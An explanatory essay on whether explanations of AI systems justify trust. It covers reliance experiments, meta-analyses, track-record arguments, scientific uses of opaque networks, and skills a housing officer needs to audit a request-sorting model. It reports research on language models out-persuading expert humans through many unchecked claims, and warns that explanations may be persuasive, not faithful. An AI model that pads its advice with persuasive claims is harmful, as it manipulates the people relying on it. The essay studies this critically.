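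The way an explanation is tested can also make it look more accurate than it is. To test a circuit, researchers remove the rest of the model and measure how well the circuit does alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One keeps only the connections in the circuit. The other, which is more common, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit. The second way raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which means that much of the apparent success of a circuit tested this way comes from connections outside it.

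### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She pointed out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputed the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns.

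Pafla and colleagues give an imaginary example from a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It adds up four yes-or-no facts:

s = 1.0 (abnormal heart trace) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause other than the heart)

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. A patient qualifies if the score s is at least 2. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace and no other obvious cause scores 1.5 while the troponin result is pending, and 2.5 if it comes back raised. The nurse can tell the doctor exactly why the decision changed and what would reverse it. In the same example, a chatbot gives sensible reasons for its advice, but when the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it says that depends on the overall picture.

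The formula is the model, so it describes the model accurately, but it can still be wrong about patients. It gives no evidence that 0.5 is the right weight for age, and if troponin and the heart trace usually change together, their separate weights may not reflect what each contributes to the risk. Readable models also become hard to read as they grow, like the decision tree with a million rules.

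The larger limit is that many tasks don't come as a table with meaningful columns. "Abnormal heart trace" is a simple yes or no only because a cardiologist, or perhaps another neural network, has already interpreted the trace. Nobody knows how to recognise a face or translate a novel by adding up four facts. For such tasks, one option is to train the network to be easier to read, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero. Barez and colleagues include this approach in their survey.

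Another option is to use a deep network to find a pattern and then discard the network, as Goodfire did with Pleiades. That work produced a small formula for detecting Alzheimer's, which is the kind of readable model Rudin recommends.

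## What explanations do to trust, and what else trust can rest on

The nurse in the chest-pain example can check the advice against the formula that produced it. People who use a deep network have no such formula, so developers often give them an explanation, hoping to increase their trust. Davis and colleagues reviewed the history of the idea that explanations increase trust and found that it came largely from people who wanted others to adopt their systems. The phrase "appropriate trust" became common only after DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016.

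### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Reliance means acting on that party's advice. A driver without a map in an unfamiliar city may rely on a navigation app she doesn't trust.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that trust between people also depends on motives. A patient trusts her doctor partly because she thinks he wants her to get well, but an AI system has no goodwill towards her. Most experiments use the word more loosely, to mean confidence that the system will be right. This trust is warranted if it rises and falls with the system's reliability at the task. For example, someone who uses a translation program for menus but not for contracts has warranted trust if the program translates menus well and contracts badly.

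A questionnaire can't show whether trust is warranted, so researchers count how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. In one common design, people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Schemmer and colleagues defined two rates for this design in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

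relative AI reliance = (switched to the correct advice) / (started wrong, advice correct)

relative self-reliance = (kept the right answer) / (started right, advice incorrect)

A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Warranted trust requires high scores on both.

Suppose a loan officer follows 60% of an AI's correct advice and 40% of its incorrect advice. The bank then adds explanations, and she follows 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the incorrect advice. She trusts the AI more, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Whether she makes better decisions depends on how often the AI is correct. The table covers 100 yes-or-no decisions, and each sum adds the correct advice she follows to the incorrect advice she rejects.

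| Correct advice | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations | If she always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 64 + 8 = 72 | 80 |
| 50 of 100 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 50 |
| 20 of 100 | 12 + 48 = 60 | 16 + 32 = 48 | 20 |

A study that used the first AI and measured only her accuracy would report that explanations helped a lot, but telling her to agree with the AI more often could have had the same effect.

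### Explanations that mostly increase agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices with results much like those in the first row. The 240 participants, who had experience buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs and technical data, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the data alone, or both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

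| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Advice, verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The last group followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often than the first group, and incorrect advice 8.4 points more often. Its accuracy was about five points higher. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the difference would have been less than one point. All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

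The written explanations alone did slightly better. With them, people followed correct advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%) and rejected incorrect advice less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), though the drop in rejection could easily be chance. The experiment found no sign that people's judgement improved, but it was too small to rule out some improvement.

Showing people the AI's two separate verdicts comes close to testing an empty explanation. The researchers made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the verdicts agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

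Other experiments found a clearer drawback. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people shown examples as explanations switched to correct advice more often than people shown only a list of important features. But they were also worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that discusses its explanations with the user. People who trusted the system more were likewise better at accepting correct advice and worse at resisting incorrect advice. Trust did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of their decisions.

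### Explanations that help people catch errors

Explanations can do better when they give people something to check. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people identified a tree from a picture of a single leaf, a task few of them could do alone. When they saw only the AI's answer, they scored about as well as the AI, which suggests that they accepted nearly all of its answers. When the AI also explained its answer with example pictures, which they could compare with the leaf, they scored higher than the AI, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes.

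Mishra and colleagues cite research in which whether people could verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they got an explanation. In another experiment they cite, contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. A flawed explanation can therefore be useful if the reader can see the flaw.

People may also rely on an AI less when they look at the evidence behind its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

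In medicine the results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34. Some of that improvement comes from the AI's advice itself. In one study, for example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

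*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, which is what warranted trust requires. Occasionally, explanations made clinicians accept more incorrect advice. Experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones, which makes sense because they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong.

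### What the pooled studies show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. Compared with people given only the advice, they did 0.09 standard deviations better. This smaller difference is what the explanations added, and it would move an average person to about the 54th percentile.

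Even that may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could have been zero, while in those with the highest it was 0.28. Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The analysis covers only tasks where people choose between fixed options. It also excludes studies that gave explanations after a task to help people learn for the next one, so it isn't evidence against using explanations to teach.

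The link between explainability and trust is also modest. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, which means that differences in explainability account for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences in trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more favorably.

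Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation made little difference to their trust. They trusted the tool mostly because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company looking for profit.

### When the explainer is also a persuader

Language models now write many explanations, and they are better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent an average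 of eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other party had made things up.

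This is worrying when the same model recommends a decision and explains it. Every added reason, true or not, could make the advice more convincing, and the effect should be worst for readers who can't check the reasons. A company could cause this unintentionally by training its model on users' ratings of explanations, since that may reward the persuasive ones. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people gave higher ratings to explanations that helped them more.

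The comparison has limits. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade, and opinions about policy can't be checked against a correct answer the way an estimate of a car's price can. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. But a loan officer may act within minutes of reading an explanation, when the effect is still strong. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping explanations short and linking each claim to evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest that when a system's sources conflict, the explanation should be about the conflict instead of making a separate case for each source.

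### Trusting a track record

People trust many things they don't understand because those things have worked before. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this kind of trust for medical AI, which they call "computational reliabilism". They argue that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the network and includes validation tests, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

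Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't justify trust in a model. Suppose a second program draws a heat map to explain a skin-cancer classifier. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the map describes the classifier, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. The map could well be misleading, since some heat maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. But the doctor doesn't need an endless series of explanations, because researchers can test the map by changing the highlighted part of the picture and running the classifier again. Their argument therefore shows that explanations need a track record too, but not that they are useless.

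A track record can be strong evidence. If a system makes no mistakes on 300 test cases, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This calculation requires no knowledge of the network, but it assumes that future cases will be like the test cases.

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that careful validation of medical AI matters more than explanation. He argued that medicine already relies on evidence that a treatment works, even when no one knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues later made a similar case, calling current explanations for decisions about individual patients "a false hope", as quoted by Atf and Lewis.

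The comparison with aspirin is good up to a point, but a medical AI's track record goes out of date sooner. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a hospital can replace its scanners and a developer can update a model overnight. Explanations can expose a fault that tests miss. A network that diagnoses lung disease from the ward's stamp on a scan could pass every test at that hospital, but its developers would notice the fault if a faithful heat map showed a bright patch over the stamp. This is a reason to give developers explanations, even if the explanations don't help a doctor decide about one patient.

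Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability is enough to justify acting. A system might reliably predict that an operation will give a patient another year of life, but the patient might prefer a shorter time at home. The doctor is justified in believing the prediction, but has to discuss with the patient what to do.

### Pictures of a black hole

Astronomers face a harder version of the problem, because they can't travel to a black hole to check whether a picture of it is right. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to approximate a single dish as wide as the Earth. The telescopes sample only a few points of that dish, so many pictures fit the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps using assumptions such as smoothness. The analysis is slow. The team published its famous picture in 2019 from observations made in 2017. Planned telescopes will collect far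 more data, so astronomers are considering machine learning.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method if it satisfies certain conditions:

- Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices introduce.
- Researchers test it first on subjects they have already studied by other means.
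- When they use it on something new, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough to monitor a black hole the telescope has already imaged, but the fourth matters when astronomers want to see something for the first time.

An algorithm called PRIMO shows how hard the fourth can be to meet. It produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original, using patterns learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots. PRIMO doesn't use a deep network, and its opacity comes mainly from the simulations. The detail finer than the telescopes can resolve depends on those simulations, so astronomers have no observations to check it against, and Doboszewski and Elder don't consider conclusions drawn from it reliable. PRIMO also can't easily provide independent confirmation of the original picture, because it analyses the same data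 and partly relies on a mass estimate derived from those data.

Trust is easier to justify in asteroid searches, because people can check the results. In one project, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble telescope. Researchers trained a Google system on the volunteers' classifications and ran it on the full archive, where it found 2,487 more. The scientists confirmed 1,701 of these, leaving nearly a third unconfirmed. Doboszewski and Elder rightly regard this as a good use of an opaque method, but trust should rest on the system together with the people who check its output. Their checks can't reveal the trails that the system missed.

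### Where the test cases run out

A track record shows only how a system performed in the situations where people tested it, and without knowing what a network learned, they can't easily tell where else it will work. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of a network that Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained on simulated galaxies. It could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe to within about 10%. But networks trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set, and vice versa. Someone who had tested the network only on the first set would have had good reason to trust it.

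In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this limits deep learning as a whole. Researchers have found regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance, but these usually hold only in closely related settings. The theory of gravity, by contrast, covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

This is the best argument for understanding a network as well as testing it. If the cosmologists knew which property of the galaxies their network used, they could work out whether that property means the same thing in another simulation or in real galaxies. An explanation can help with this only if it is faithful to the network and covers untested cases. Few explanations of large networks meet that standard, so for now most users have to judge how closely a new case resembles the tested ones.

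### Discovery and justification

Sometimes people don't have to trust the network at all. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream doesn't have to explain the dream, because the evidence for the idea comes from experiments. Duede argues that an opaque network can be a source of ideas in the same way.

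His main example concerns mathematical knots, which are like knotted loops of string. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected to their algebraic ones. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, so the properties were probably connected. The researchers then measured which inputs mattered most to the predictions, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, found exceptions to it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be valid even if all the network's predictions had been wrong.

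Duede gives a similar example that doesn't involve a proof. A network predicted the locations of an earthquake's aftershocks much better than the best theory did, scoring 0.85 against the theory's 0.583 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists hadn't previously considered these quantities relevant to aftershocks. They can now justify a revised theory in the usual way, by showing that it fits known physics and predicts aftershocks.

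This approach works only when people have another way to check the result. If a network's output is itself the conclusion, as in a diagnosis, Duede thinks opacity remains a problem, because most sciences require more than past accuracy. Durán and Jongsma would accept a strong enough record as grounds for belief. Their view is more practical for a doctor who has to decide today, because she often has no other check. But it makes her depend on how closely her patient resembles the people in the tests.

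### Proofs that nobody has to understand

A machine-checked proof can justify a conclusion with almost no need for anyone to understand it. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a small program to check every step. In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, produced Lean proofs for three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One of them was Problem 6, which only five contestants fully solved.

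A mathematician can be sure of a theorem with a machine-checked proof without following the proof or knowing anything about the AI that found it. She does need to understand what the theorem states, because a careless statement can have a correct proof but mean something other than its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when the numbers belong to the type that has no negatives. The checking program also has to work properly, but it is far smaller than a neural network, and people can read it.

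Mathematicians want more than this certainty. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that their real goal is to help people understand mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. An engineer who wants to know whether a faster algorithm is possible may need only the answer, but a mathematician also wants an idea she can use on the next problem. In the knot example, people got both because they formulated the conjecture and proved it themselves.

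### Reasons owed to the person affected

A bank may owe an applicant whose loan it refuses more than a model with a good track record. If the model is right about 95% of applicants, the bank may have good reason to use it, but the applicant still doesn't know whether she is one of the other 5%. To contest the decision, she has to know what it depended on, such as a debt she has already repaid. Atf and Lewis use "explicability" for the broader demand that people affected by an output be able to understand it and, if necessary, challenge it.

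Even a model that made no mistakes might not satisfy her. If it used postcodes to predict perfectly who would repay, she could still object that the bank should judge her on what she has done, not where she lives. The bank could not answer that objection by testing the model's accuracy. It would have to defend its choice of reasons, and an unfaithful explanation would leave her arguing about the wrong ones.

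A patient may see things differently. Many people would sensibly choose an opaque test that is right 95% of the time over a doctor who explains everything and is right 85% of the time. The patient and the hospital both want the right diagnosis, but the applicant may want something different from the bank, so she has less reason to be satisfied with evidence that the model serves the bank well.

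## What users need to know and be able to do

A loan applicant, a doctor and an office worker may all have to judge an AI system whose internal workings they can't read. An imaginary example shows most of the skills they need. A housing officer's employer has bought a language model that sorts tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine, handling 1,000 a month. The officer can read any request and see how the model classified it, but she can't inspect the model's activations and wouldn't understand them if she could.

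### Asking what the system was tested on

The supplier advertises 95% accuracy. About one request in ten is urgent, so a program that marked every request as routine would be about 90% accurate while missing every urgent one. The officer therefore needs to know how well the model does on urgent requests. She should also ask where the test requests came from, who decided the right answers, and whether the supplier has changed the model since. If the test requests were also in the training data, a good score may only show that the model memorised them.

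She needs to know enough to notice when her tenants' requests differ from those in the test, but she doesn't need to know everything in the training data. If the supplier tested the model only on typed requests in English from one large city, she has no evidence yet about how it handles handwritten letters from villages.

### Estimating an error rate from a sample

Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of the requests, or 50 a month. The officer picks 30 at random and decides on each one before looking at the model's verdict, so that it doesn't influence her. On average she will catch

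30 × 0.05 = 1.5 errors

and the chance that she finds none at all is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

So in about one month out of five, the model will look perfect. She would have to check about 60 requests to bring that chance down to 5%.

Her estimate of the error rate will be rough too. If she finds one error in 30, the rate in her sample is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. If she finds none, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. These figures hold only if she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 70% of them, she will catch about one on average, and the chance of finding none rises to 34%.

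The overall rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are urgent requests that the model marked as routine, which means it misses a fifth of all urgent requests. A random sample of 30 requests will contain only about three urgent ones, and more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55) it will include none of the 20 that the model missed.

A random sample is good for estimating how often the model fails, but it leaves 48 or 49 of the month's errors in place. To catch more of them, the officer has to look where they are likely to be. Suppose 100 of the requests are handwritten, and the model gets 32 of those wrong, compared with 18 of the other 900. If she checks 30 handwritten requests, she will catch 9.6 errors on average instead of 1.5. She can't then announce that the model is wrong 32% of the time. She has to weight each group by its size:

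0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The officer had to suspect that handwriting might cause trouble before she could know to check it separately. She can list how her requests differ from the supplier's test cases, such as in language, length, age of the buildings and kind of heating. Each difference is a reason to sample the requests that have it, but it doesn't prove that the model fails on them.

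Her own sense of what is unusual is an imperfect guide. People expect a model that solves a hard problem to solve an easier one, but language models often don't. The model may easily handle a request that looks odd to her, yet misread an ordinary-looking one because it contains a local nickname for a boiler. She also can't rely on the model to sound unsure when a request is beyond its abilities. And since a supplier can update a model overnight, a sample from March may be little help in judging the version in use in June.

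### Changing one thing at a time

The officer begins to suspect that the model favors well-written requests. To test this, she can take 40 requests, add spelling mistakes to each without changing the facts, and run both versions through the model. Comparing its verdicts on good and bad spellers wouldn't settle the question, because the two groups may also have different problems with their homes.

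Language models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so she also runs the unaltered requests a second time. If the verdict changes for 2 of the 40 requests on the plain rerun and for 12 with spelling mistakes, about ten of the changes are due to the spelling. She should also try a change that ought to matter, such as adding that the leak has reached the fuse box, to check that the model doesn't ignore important details too.

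Researchers use the same logic in activation patching when they compare two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The officer needs the habit of asking what else changed, but she doesn't need the researchers' tools.

### Judging what an explanation can show

The model explains one verdict by writing that the leak is slow. The officer can easily check whether the tenant wrote that, and she knows enough about plumbing to judge whether a slow leak can wait. But she can't determine from either check whether the model used this fact to reach its verdict. To test that, she can change "slow" to "fast" and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the speed of the leak probably wasn't decisive, even though the model cited it.

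The first two checks may be enough for her daily work. If the tenant never wrote that the leak was slow, she has reason to distrust this verdict without learning anything about the network. But if her employer wants to defend the model's decisions to tenants, it needs to know that the stated reasons are the ones that actually led to those decisions.

### Deciding when to defer and when to refuse

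The officer can't read all 1,000 requests, or there would be no point in having the model. If reading a request catches any error, it is worth reading when

error rate × cost of an error > cost of reading

If reading a request takes 3 minutes and the average error wastes 40 minutes of somebody's time, she should read any group of requests in which the model is wrong more than 3/40, or 7.5%, of the time. She should therefore read the handwritten requests, where the model is wrong 32% of the time, but not the others, where it is wrong 2% of the time. A request that mentions a smell of gas should go to a person regardless, because an error there could put people in danger.

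A small sample may not show whether the error rate is above or below 7.5%. One error in 30 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. Two errors in 100 would be enough to show that the rate is below 7.5%, because the range would then be about 0.2% to 7.0%.

Users sometimes find it harder to defer to a system than to reject its advice. An earlier review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, the source of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So a user who knows that a system is more accurate than she is should override it only for a specific reason, such as a relevant fact that wasn't in its input.

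The studies may underestimate how well people can do this. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The housing officer can do better if the repair team tells her what it found at each address. Those findings are also a better standard for her sample than her own reading of the request.

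### Who needs which skills

Few people have the time, access and knowledge to do all of this, so the table divides the work by what each group can do. The housing officer counts as a domain expert here, and auditors are specialists who examine a system for someone else.

| Skill | Lay users | Domain experts | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what was tested | Ask whether anyone tested this use | Compare the test cases with their own | Examine the test data and how people labelled it |
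| Estimating error rates | Note the errors they come across | Check random samples against known outcomes | Take large samples of every important group |
| Contrasting cases | Change one fact and ask again | Choose changes that should and shouldn't matter | Run thousands of pairs, with reruns for comparison |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Notice an unusual case and ask a person | Say which differences are likely to matter | Measure accuracy on new groups and after updates |
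| Explanations | Check the facts they mention | Judge whether the reasons are sound | Test whether the model used those reasons |
| Deferring or refusing | Get a second opinion when the stakes are high | Override for a specific reason | Recommend limits on use, or withdrawal |

Lay users' tasks require no mathematics, but experts' tasks require some comfort with numbers. In the small 2020 study by Gleaves and colleagues, people who did well on tests of numeracy and of resisting an obvious wrong answer were more likely to say they could make sense of a system's output. One test question was about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who check their first answer to such a question may also be more likely to check a model's output.

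### How this list compares with AI literacy frameworks

Educators usually call these skills "AI literacy". Duri Long and Brian Magerko's influential 2020 definition includes being able to evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool. They listed 17 competencies, several of which prepare people for the housing officer's task, such as knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses, understanding that systems learn from data, and interpreting data critically. Others are about the technology more broadly, such as recognising which devices use AI and knowing how computers sense the world.

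UNESCO's 2024 framework for students has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. Students progress from understanding to applying to creating. In 2025, the OECD and the European Commission published a draft framework for schools with 22 competences. Some are close to the skills above, including deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output, and whether a task suits AI.

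These frameworks cover much that the housing officer's list leaves out, such as the energy AI uses and whether a system should exist at all. They are less specific about testing. A 14-year-old who has learned about opinion polls could estimate an error rate from a sample, but none of the frameworks lists this as a separate competency, so a student could learn that AI makes mistakes without learning how to estimate how often.

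### Trials of opening models to non-experts

Another approach is to show people how a model works, in the hope that this helps them judge it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that lets people without training use the logit lens and activation patching on large open-weight models. The site displays a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer, and each cell shows the lens's top-ranked word. To patch an activation, a learner drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.

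Before designing it, the researchers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who ran ready-made code to use the logit lens. Nine of the ten who finished found something interesting. One student tested for stereotypes by giving the model the pairs man and woman, king and queen, and actor and actress, followed by "pilot". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

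The student didn't know how to turn this into a conclusion about the model in general. Another student produced more variations of a prompt than there was time to read. The students could think of questions and write single prompts, but they struggled to design experiments that would answer those questions. The housing officer faces the same difficulty with spelling, and seeing inside the model didn't remove it.

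The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that runs the small model GPT-2 and shows how its parts work together. Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI each used one of the tools and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the study detected no difference in knowledge, but Transformer Explainer may well have taught more. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and the gap narrows to 0.9 without that question. Nobody took the test beforehand and there was no group without a tool, so the study couldn't measure how much either group learned.

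How people used the tools differed much more. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens users' prompts often borrowed a pattern from the tutorial. After an exercise showing that the model has only the information in the prompt, one participant typed "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday", which is a well-designed test with content the participant chose.

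The comparison exaggerates how much more curious PatchLens made people. Every unit of its tutorial suggested that learners try their own prompt, and the site does nothing until someone enters one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Still, both sites accepted any text, and people wrote their own tests where the tutorial had shown them how. So teachers could give learners patterns such as "change one fact and ask again" as well as facts about networks.

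Lincroft and colleagues describe earlier trials with mixed results. Aeree Cho and colleagues, who built Transformer Explainer, found that its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read a blog post or watched a video. Zhao and colleagues compared interactive web pages on four topics with static PDFs of the same material and with no tutorial. The interactive pages improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every condition.

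Zhao and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of language models is harder to learn than topics with a concrete framework. But scores also fell among people who had no tutorial, so the teaching can't fully explain the drop. The later questions may have been harder, or people may have been tired. Lincroft and colleagues think the way the page represented the model may also have contributed, since their own participants complained more about the controls than about the subject.

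Three other trials measured what people did with a chatbot afterwards, which is closer to what the housing officer needs:

- Puppart and Aru gave people a short explanation of how a model works and what its limits are. They accepted as many incorrect recommendations as before and ignored more correct ones.
- Clerc and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop for students, who became better at rephrasing questions and at judging whether answers were right.
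- Vu and colleagues warned people in advance about misleading output, and they then checked answers more often.

The explanation in the first trial seems to have made people more suspicious in general without making them more skilled. The other two trials are more encouraging, but three trials with different tasks can't show which kind of teaching works best. None of this research shows that looking at a model's activations makes people better at evaluating it. Showing this would require a trial in which people use PatchLens or a similar tool and then try to find a chatbot's errors.

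### Self-rated and tested literacy

Most researchers have measured how well people understand AI by asking them, which is easier than testing them. Tomáš Lintner reviewed 16 published AI literacy scales in 2024 and found that 13 relied on self-ratings and only three on performance.

Participants in the PatchLens study answered questions on nine topics, then immediately rated how well they could explain each one. In each group, people with higher ratings tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), so a rating is some evidence of knowledge. But the PatchLens group rated itself slightly higher than the other group (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) despite scoring lower, so a researcher who relied on the ratings might have wrongly concluded that the PatchLens group knew more. A quarter of the participants gave themselves the same rating for all nine topics, so a teacher couldn't use their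 ratings to decide which topics to work on.

One of the three topics on which the PatchLens group did worst was the difference between a model being confident and being correct. It was also among the topics where they overrated themselves most. For someone who has to decide whether to believe a chatbot, few of the nine topics matter more. (The researchers had only two questions on it, so this pattern could be chance.)

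Gleaves and colleagues found a similar gap among people with more experience. Those who already used AI or other formal methods at work tended to feel that the systems helped them discover new things, but they didn't necessarily gain meaningful insights. In the workshop for philosophy students, confidence fell among those who had started out most confident. They were making competent observations at the time, so the drop may have been an improvement.

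These results matter for public policy because governments want to certify AI literacy. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reported such a plan in November. Two weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announced that ministers had approved conclusions calling for people of all ages to have the skills to engage critically with AI. A certificate would mean more if students earned it by finding errors in AI outputs rather than by rating themselves or recalling what a neuron is.

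### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several rules about what people should know or be able to find out. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, weakened the rule on AI literacy and postponed others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording together.

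| Provision | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 (literacy) | Organisations that supply or use AI must support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
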